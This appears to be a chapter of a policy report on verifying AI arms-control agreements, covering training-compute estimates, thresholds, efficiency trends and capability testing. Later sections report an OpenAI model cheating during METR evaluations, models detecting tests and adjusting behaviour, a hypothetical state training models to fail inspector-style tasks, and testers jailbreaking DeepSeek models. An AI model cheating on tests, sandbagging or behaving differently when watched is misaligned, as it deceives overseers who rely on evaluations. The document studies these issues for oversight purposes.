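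Inspections remain the most direct way to settle doubts about a particular building, but a lower limit means inspectors need access to far more sites. They might need to visit a few hundred industrial sites to check for a 10 MW data centre, but to check for 16 chips they would need the right to enter almost any office, laboratory or barracks with a server room. Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of access makes states prefer no agreement.

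## Estimating the computation behind a model

A record of chips and sites shows how much computation a country could do, but compute thresholds apply to the computation that went into one model. No sensor can measure that from outside, so analysts have to estimate it, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips the developer used and how long they ran.

### Two ways to count the operations

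The first method needs the number of parameters *N*, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns, and the number of tokens *D*, the fragments of words it learns from:

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI derived this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each of the *N* parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4*N*. The formula ignores the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, put that work at under 10 percent of the total for the models it analysed.

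The formula is reliable for ordinary models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how to divide compute between model size and data, lists 6.88 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 67 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 6.83 × 10^23. Checking the same list against the formula also reveals what must be a misprint. The listed figure for 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens is a tenth of the formula's result, and it is lower than the listed figure for a smaller model trained on less data.

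Computation is easier to misestimate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Analysts should count only the active parameters, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, does. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, with 40 billion active for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who counted all 600 billion parameters would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

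The second method works from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips}\times\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilization}\times\text{seconds}.$$

The earlier example of 10,000 H100-equivalents used this formula. It assumed that the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed (a utilization of 40 percent), which gave about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days.

Outsiders rarely know the utilization. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) treats 30 percent as a reasonable baseline, which would lower the estimate to 2.3 × 10^25. Anything from 20 to 50 percent is plausible, which gives a range of 1.6 to 3.9 × 10^25. Outsiders also need to know when the run started and stopped, and whether it used the whole cluster.

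The table compares this cluster, at 40 percent utilization, with the main legal thresholds.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of "systemic risk" | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California law; formerly a US executive order | 9½ months |

When both sets of facts are available, an inspector can use each method to check the other. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could train a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 26 trillion tokens. If a developer declared that model but its chips had done three times as much computation, an inspector would want to know what the rest was for. The explanation may be innocent, since developers also run experiments and restart failed runs.

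### What developers disclose

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers published the parameters, tokens and total FLOP for every model they compared with GPT-3. Such tables have become rare. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 open models from 17 families against 24 criteria in *What Carries Forward*. Only two models met the criterion for reporting the compute used in the final training run. Across successive releases, they counted 28 cases where a criterion was newly met and 38 where one was no longer met. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from meeting six criteria to meeting three over its series of releases. Even OLMo, a family built to be reproducible, lost credit for training compute between its second and third versions.

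These results somewhat overstate the gap. Some developers reported chip-hours or a compute budget but failed the compute criterion because they didn't explain their method or say which stage of training the figure covered. Also, 37 of the 41 entries met the criterion for data size, and anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Analysts can therefore usually apply 6*ND* to an open model even if its developer never mentions compute.

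No reliable public estimate exists of the training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers publish neither the size of the model nor the amount of training data. An outsider can still calculate a ceiling from the hardware. The 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. The real run might have used a tenth of the site, or several sites together, so the ceiling is a poor guide to the compute used for any particular model.

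The law fills only part of this gap. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, the developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The developer may use either estimation method if it records which one it used and the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that the total must include the main run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines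 and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An error of 30 percent is small for this field and would matter only for a run close to the threshold. The larger problem for an arms control planner is that developers report the figure to the AI Office but need not publish it. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

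American rules require less disclosure. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have set its threshold at $100 million in training costs (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). The state's later Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to publish their training compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

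### How better methods erode a threshold

If algorithmic efficiency rises *g*-fold a year, a model that needed *C* FLOP at the start needs only *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. A developer who stays exactly at a fixed threshold *T* can therefore build what would once have taken

$$T\times g^{t}.$$

The table applies this to a 10^25 FLOP threshold over two years, using three published values of *g* discussed below. The last column shows how many H100-equivalents would be needed to reproduce the original 10^25 FLOP model in 29 days. The initial number is 10,000.

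| Yearly gain | What 10^25 FLOP buys after two years | Compute needed for the original model | H100-equivalents for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | What once took 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | What once took 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 |
| 16-fold | What once took 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 39 |

Satellites can detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents fairly reliably. Even at the slowest of these rates, a project that now needs a site just large enough to detect would in two years need only one with as much cooling equipment as a hospital. At the fastest rate, it would fit in a server room.

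### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, finds that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. The estimates differ for several reasons, and better data would remove only some of them.

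The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from text. The paper wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Ho accepts the criticism that this could bias the result badly, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

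Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got sixfold by a different route. They combined scores from many tests into a single capability score and split its growth into two parts, the effect of more compute and the effect of better methods. If capability rises by *k* for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and by Δ*b* a year at fixed compute, the yearly efficiency gain is

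$$g = e^{\Delta b/k} = e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6.$$

*k* is hard to pin down because Ho and colleagues could estimate it from only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models gave *k* = 0.20 and a fourfold gain. The Llama 3.1 models gave *k* = 0.12 and a twentyfold gain, because a lower *k* means that compute matters less and better methods must explain more of the progress. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for the gain is 1 to 50.

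The highest of the three figures measures a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. It comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025); MIRI is also the institute that proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP. For each level of capability, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with record-low compute. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, with weights the author chose, is 60-fold. Lines through so few models can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which amounts to a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year.

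Experiments avoid this problem but tend to give lower estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM to reach a modest score, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Its advantage grew with the scale of training. By extending the trend to 2023 training budgets, they account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in Ho's 2024 paper. They attribute 88 percent of their total, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. But their experiments were tiny, and their conclusion depends on extrapolating the trend by several orders of magnitude.

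They also show that the measured efficiency gain depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero.

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both at once cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57-fold a year, although the two factors multiply to 44. Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements combined to less than their product. The experiment used at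 most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and the researchers expect some improvements to matter only at larger scales.

A planner worried about who will match last year's best models should give most weight to the catch-up estimates, even though they are noisy. They include the shortcuts that followers use, while most of the lower figures omit some of these. The lower figures are more relevant to how fast the leaders could advance if their compute were frozen. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a cap on compute would also slow the discovery of better methods, so the cap would lose its effect more slowly. That would help arms control, but nobody has tested it at close to the relevant scale.

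### What a count of training compute leaves out

An estimate that counts only pre-training now misses more of a model's training compute than it did in 2024, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training in *Training Compute Thresholds* because later fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute and, in almost every case they knew of, no more than 14 percent. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and 18 months of improvement came from what OpenAI did after pre-training. If so, a monitor who counted only pre-training would have recorded one model and missed all of that improvement.

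The EU's broader definition in principle covers the computation used for reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't check the amount. Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the first formula neatly because the model generates many attempts before it learns from any of them, and developers seldom say how many. Epoch AI finds too little public data on this stage even to estimate a trend.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a different error. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If the teacher belonged to a foreign company, the student's developer would have no large run to declare. However, a student doesn't normally surpass its teacher, so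 a threshold can still show who might build a capability first.

A developer can also use less compute for training and more for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers at once, but might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts and picks the best. The paper also surveys existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference compute.

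### How many copies a state can run

For armed forces, the number of copies of a model they can run may matter more than how it was trained. One copy of a good AI system for finding software flaws is a useful assistant, while 50,000 copies could search a whole country's networks. The formula for training also gives the cost of running a model. Producing a token takes only the forward part of the calculation, about 2*N* operations, so

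$$\text{copies}=\frac{\text{chips}\times\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilization}}{2N\times\text{tokens per second per copy}}.$$

Take the cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents and the model with 200 billion active parameters. Running a model usually keeps chips less busy than training does, so assume 10 percent utilization, and let each copy produce 50 tokens a second. The cluster can run

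$$\frac{10^{4}\times10^{15}\times0.1}{4\times10^{11}\times50}=50{,}000\ \text{copies}.$$

If every task needs ten times as much reasoning, the same cluster finishes a tenth as many tasks. A state with ten times the chips could make up the difference, so a large stock of chips remains an advantage even after every rival has the same model.

Inference capacity is therefore a useful indicator alongside the largest possible training run, and in one respect it is easier to estimate. It depends on a country's whole stock of chips, including those at many small sites, so analysts can estimate it from sales records without knowing what any particular cluster did. The estimate is rough because memory often limits inference more than arithmetic does and because *N* is unknown for closed models. It also misses small models that run on cheap processors inside drones or missiles.

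### Showing that a run did not happen

Estimating the computation used in a known training run is easier than showing that no secret run took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to check for secret runs. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs in a facility both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

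To rule out a large training run, a site's owner must account for almost all of its computation. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the owner must account for 92 percent of that total. The owner of a site ten times larger must account for over 99 percent. If negotiators lowered the threshold each year for two years to match threefold yearly gains in training efficiency, the smaller site's owner would also need to account for 99 percent.

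Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, partly because the two sides would need to build the trusted facility first. They see restricting the connections between groups of chips as a promising alternative. For instance, a group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have an external link with only enough bandwidth for text to pass in and out. The group could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently contribute to a large training run. To verify the restriction, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code running on the chips.

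### The dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued for governing AI through compute because chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or ideas, and few companies can make them. Heim and Koessler then argued for compute thresholds in particular. Training compute correlates with capability and is easy to calculate, and thresholds based on it spare small developers because compute tracks cost. Most importantly, a developer can estimate training compute before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same point about timing. Regulators would rather look at capabilities directly, but they often learn of these only after a system has been trained or even released.

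Sara Hooker objected, also in 2024, that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. In reply, Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk. They would use a threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, then test those models to determine what safeguards they need. They also argue that efficiency gains arrive gradually, so regulators would have time to adjust.

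This reply is convincing for domestic regulation, where an unnecessary review means some paperwork for a company, but much less so for arms control. A treaty that bans training above a threshold has no second stage, so the compute figure alone determines what is forbidden, and every failure of the proxy either stops a harmless project or permits a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not determine the final restrictions. Their argument supports requiring notice of large training runs much better than it supports banning them.

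Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's argument that compute thresholds become obsolete. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which its drafters set in 2023 with the technology of the time in mind. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold, and experts and EU governments had asked it to, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy going wrong, and instead defines frontier AI by test performance, as anything no more than a year behind the best.

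The evidence better supports the claim that compute and capability go together. The compute behind the largest models has kept growing about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, despite disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Many observers had taken that model as a test of bigger pre-training, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* describes the headlines declaring that scaling was dead. In the data of Ho and colleagues, capability still rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, and using ten times as much compute raises it about as much as 1.3 years of better methods. A developer with far more compute than everyone else is therefore very likely to have one of the most capable models. But each year there is less reason to infer that a developer below a fixed compute threshold is harmless.

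Defenders of thresholds answer that the limits can be changed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want to be able to halt large training runs worldwide, suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. That is sensible, but the panel would need to know the training compute of the newest and most efficient models, which developers have largely stopped publishing, and it would act only after someone had already shown how to use less compute. A treaty could instead lower the limit on a fixed schedule, but the parties would have to agree on a rate. If they assumed that efficiency improved threefold a year when it actually improved 16-fold, the limit would be 28 times too high after two years.

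## Testing models for militarily relevant abilities

Evaluators with access to a model can test its abilities directly instead of inferring them from the compute used to train it. Better algorithms make compute thresholds obsolete by letting developers reach the same abilities with less compute, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network remains valid however little compute was used. However, an evaluator needs a copy of the model or permission to send it tasks, and a foreign defence ministry is unlikely to offer either.

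Public tests mostly measure civilian skills. An index that combines many tests helps a planner compare countries' best models overall. The length of the tasks a model can complete suggests how much skilled work a state could hand over to software. Tests in a single field, such as attacking networks or working with biological viruses, come closest to measuring how useful a model would be for a particular weapon.

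### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark becomes saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, and it then can't show which of them is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI took the method, called item response theory, from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

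$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}},$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits these values to all the available results at once. Analysts can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a value of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a value of 150.

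On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 27 percent and a model at 150 would score 50 percent, a gain of 23 points. Going from 180 to 190 would add only 3 points, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can distinguish models over a wider range.

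For arms control, the index is most useful for judging who is close to the most advanced and whether the gap is closing, which affects how many states an agreement needs to include. Ho and colleagues, whose paper supplied the method, also propose using it to detect sudden accelerations in capability.

An overall score is much less useful for judging a particular threat than for comparing models in general. Two models can have the same score although one is far better at attacking networks, and a planner worried about cyberattacks would need to know which. The size of a gap between scores is also hard to interpret. A higher score is good evidence that a model is better, but a rise from 150 to 160 may matter more or less to an army than a rise from 140 to 150. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes the broader complaint that people often design AI tests without any formal notion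 of validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it does.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses a unit that is easier to understand, the "50% time horizon". Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

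METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a computer can check. For most of them it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model attempts each task six times with software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR then fits a curve of success against human time, which one can write as

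$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}},$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* is the steepness. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also refers to people new to the project, so a two-hour task is what a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less.

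Whether a 50 percent success rate is good enough depends on the military use. Someone probing a foreign network may accept failing half the time if the failures go unnoticed, but a commander choosing targets would need much higher reliability. If *h* is 10 hours and *s* is 0.86, the model would have an 80 percent chance of completing a two-hour task. If the curve held that far, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about three minutes. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

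Repeating an attempt helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success. Five independent attempts would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. But when METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. More attempts would have helped only with the tasks on which it was inconsistent.

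Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also require very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer whose models were in the 2-to-30-minute range could appear to be catching up very fast, and a planner who extended the trend in a straight line would predict that it would overtake the leaders earlier than it actually would.

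### Network attacks, biology and military plans

Tests of cyber skills are the easiest to interpret in military terms. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Completing a long chain of steps is harder than completing any one of them. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a model that got each one right 90 percent of the time would finish all 32 only 3 percent of the time, and a 30 percent success rate would require 96 percent on each step. A small improvement on each step can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. If evaluators report only completed attacks, such tests give little early warning. The average number of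 steps completed would show the improvement earlier.

Ten attempts also give only a rough success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent. The first completion still matters because it proves that the model can do the task, which ten failures could not have ruled out. Its relevance to war depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real target, where defenders may notice the intruder and react. Stealing files from an office network also requires different knowledge from shutting down a power station.

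For biological weapons, the main concern has been whether AI lets people without the right training do what used to require experts. Evaluators can measure this "uplift" with a randomized trial that compares people given an AI model and internet access with people given only internet access. In an early trial in 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy scores were higher with the model, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial scored written answers, which don't show whether someone could do the work in a laboratory.

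Laboratory trials avoid that problem but need a lot of people. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed at some procedure with only the internet, and AI doubles the rate to 10 percent. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 50 in each, they would expect two or three successes without AI and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore offers little reassurance. A large trial takes longer, and developers may replace the model before it is finished.

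Military planning and targeting are harder to test because plans have no agreed correct answer, and generals disagree about which ones were good even after the war. Some results on civilian tasks suggest how current models might perform. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, including some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

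Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, which would favour finding software flaws over judging whether an adversary is bluffing. If so, a state could have excellent automated hackers years before it had a model that gave useful strategic advice, and a single date for "military AI" would mislead a planner about both. But many targeting tasks are narrower than strategy. Picking out vehicles in satellite images has right answers, and a developer with enough labelled images can train a model to do it.

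### One government tests another country's models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, and the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. When CAISI's testers used a common trick for getting round the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

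CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because DeepSeek had released the models' weights and CAISI could run them on its own servers. Open weights give a foreign government something close to national technical means of verification for software. They also allow a check that seismologists lacked in the 1970s, since a Chinese laboratory can run the same tests on the same files and publish a different result.

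Weak safeguards make a model more useful to a criminal or a small group that cannot modify it. Safeguard results are almost no help in assessing the Chinese armed forces, whose engineers could train the refusals out of any model they possess. Capability scores are the relevant measure for judging a rival state, but they cover only models that a company chose to release. A better model could exist in the company's own data centre or a military one.

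CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to sell. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, but evaluators have many legitimate choices to make about a test, and they may get better results from their own country's models if they know those models best. METR first tries each model on a small set of tasks, picks the software that suits it and fixes spurious failures before the real test begins. An evaluator who did this carefully for American models and hastily for Chinese ones would overstate the gap, even without cheating. For a comparison to support negotiations, both sides would need to agree on the tasks, the supporting software and the amount of computation allowed for each attempt, and each would need the chance to prepare its own model.

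### How the tests fail

METR's time horizons show how quickly a good test can stop giving reliable results. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. Estimates can be imprecise even well below that limit. METR's best estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed. The revision made progress since GPT-4 look faster, so an analyst who compared an old estimate for one model with a new estimate for another would get a false trend.

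The worst case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated when METR tested it in June 2026. METR (2026) got three incompatible results depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
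| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At one doubling every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest value puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so even its rank depends on how cheating attempts are treated. Leaving them out gives the least precise estimate because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

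Whether to count a trick as a failure depends partly on what a planner wants to know. An employer who asks for working software has good reason to do so. But getting around a computer system's rules is close to what military hackers do, so in that field some of these "failures" may be evidence of skill. They are also evidence that the model might exceed its orders, which a commander would want to know before deploying it on a foreign network.

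Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that leading models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so tests may understate how badly they behave in practice. Their concern is misbehaviour, but tests could understate capability in the same way if an agreement relied on test scores. A state that wanted to stay under a limit could train its model to fail whenever the tasks looked like an inspector's, without giving up the ability being tested. Scores also sometimes overstate capability, because test questions leak into the training data and the model remembers the answers.

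A pass is therefore much better evidence than a failure, so test scores could help a planner show that a country has a particular ability but could rarely help an inspector show that the country lacks it.

Outsiders also often see the best models late or never. Epoch AI has no test results of its own for models that developers use only internally. METR works with developers before release but does not fully control what it publishes. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the write-up. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it can't test them all.

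In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks help to some extent because the strongest models can't yet complete them all, but they are expensive. To time one person on a month-long task, an evaluator has to pay a skilled professional for a month, and a reliable average requires more than one person. METR already uses estimates for some tasks where it lacks reliable human times. If models keep improving at close to the recent rate, evaluators will have to keep building tasks that are too long for people to complete in the time available.

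### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these tests measure existing models. A planner would also like to know whether the next model will arrive sooner than the trend suggests. Progress could speed up if AI systems did much of the research needed to improve AI. If the pace doubled, negotiators who spent three years on a treaty would face the technology they had expected after six years.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of this automation. Some come from experiments, such as comparing AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others come from staff surveys or company records, including how many researchers there are, how they spend their time, how computing is divided among activities, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking computing costs as a share of research spending. If a company spends $6 billion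 a year on computing for research and $2 billion on staff, the share is 75 percent. If computing costs rise to $18 billion and staff costs stay the same, the share rises to 90 percent. This increase could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or only that the company is running bigger experiments, so they recommend reading the metrics together.

Outsiders can estimate only a few of these. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties begin with headcount and the division of computing, for which some public information exists. Nearly everything else depends on the developer's own data. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive figures, including the division of computing and its share of spending, and perhaps publish industry totals. A government would learn about its own companies this way, but not about a rival's.

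OpenAI publishes more than most developers. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

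These figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach a 50 percent success rate on real tasks that take a person roughly two to four hours. That is well below even METR's lowest value for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

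Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert on the project might be up to ten times faster. But Naam's ratios are larger than ten, and he is probably right that real work is messier than a test with automatic marking. METR's studies also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Military work is messy too, so a planner judging what an armed force could do with a model this year should give more weight to figures from real use than to benchmark horizons. The gap is less informative about the rate of improvement, and OpenAI's figures from real work also rose quickly.

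In the most detailed outside study, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. They relied mainly on Anthropic's private version of the capabilities index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many tests of its own, so the scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

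The interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look like acceleration.

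METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, though it calls that figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. These claims are partly compatible, since spending also buys staff, data and small experiments, but they can't both be right about most of the speed-up. The cause matters to planners because, if it is spending, progress will slow when spending does, whereas if it is AI, each better model could help produce the next one sooner.

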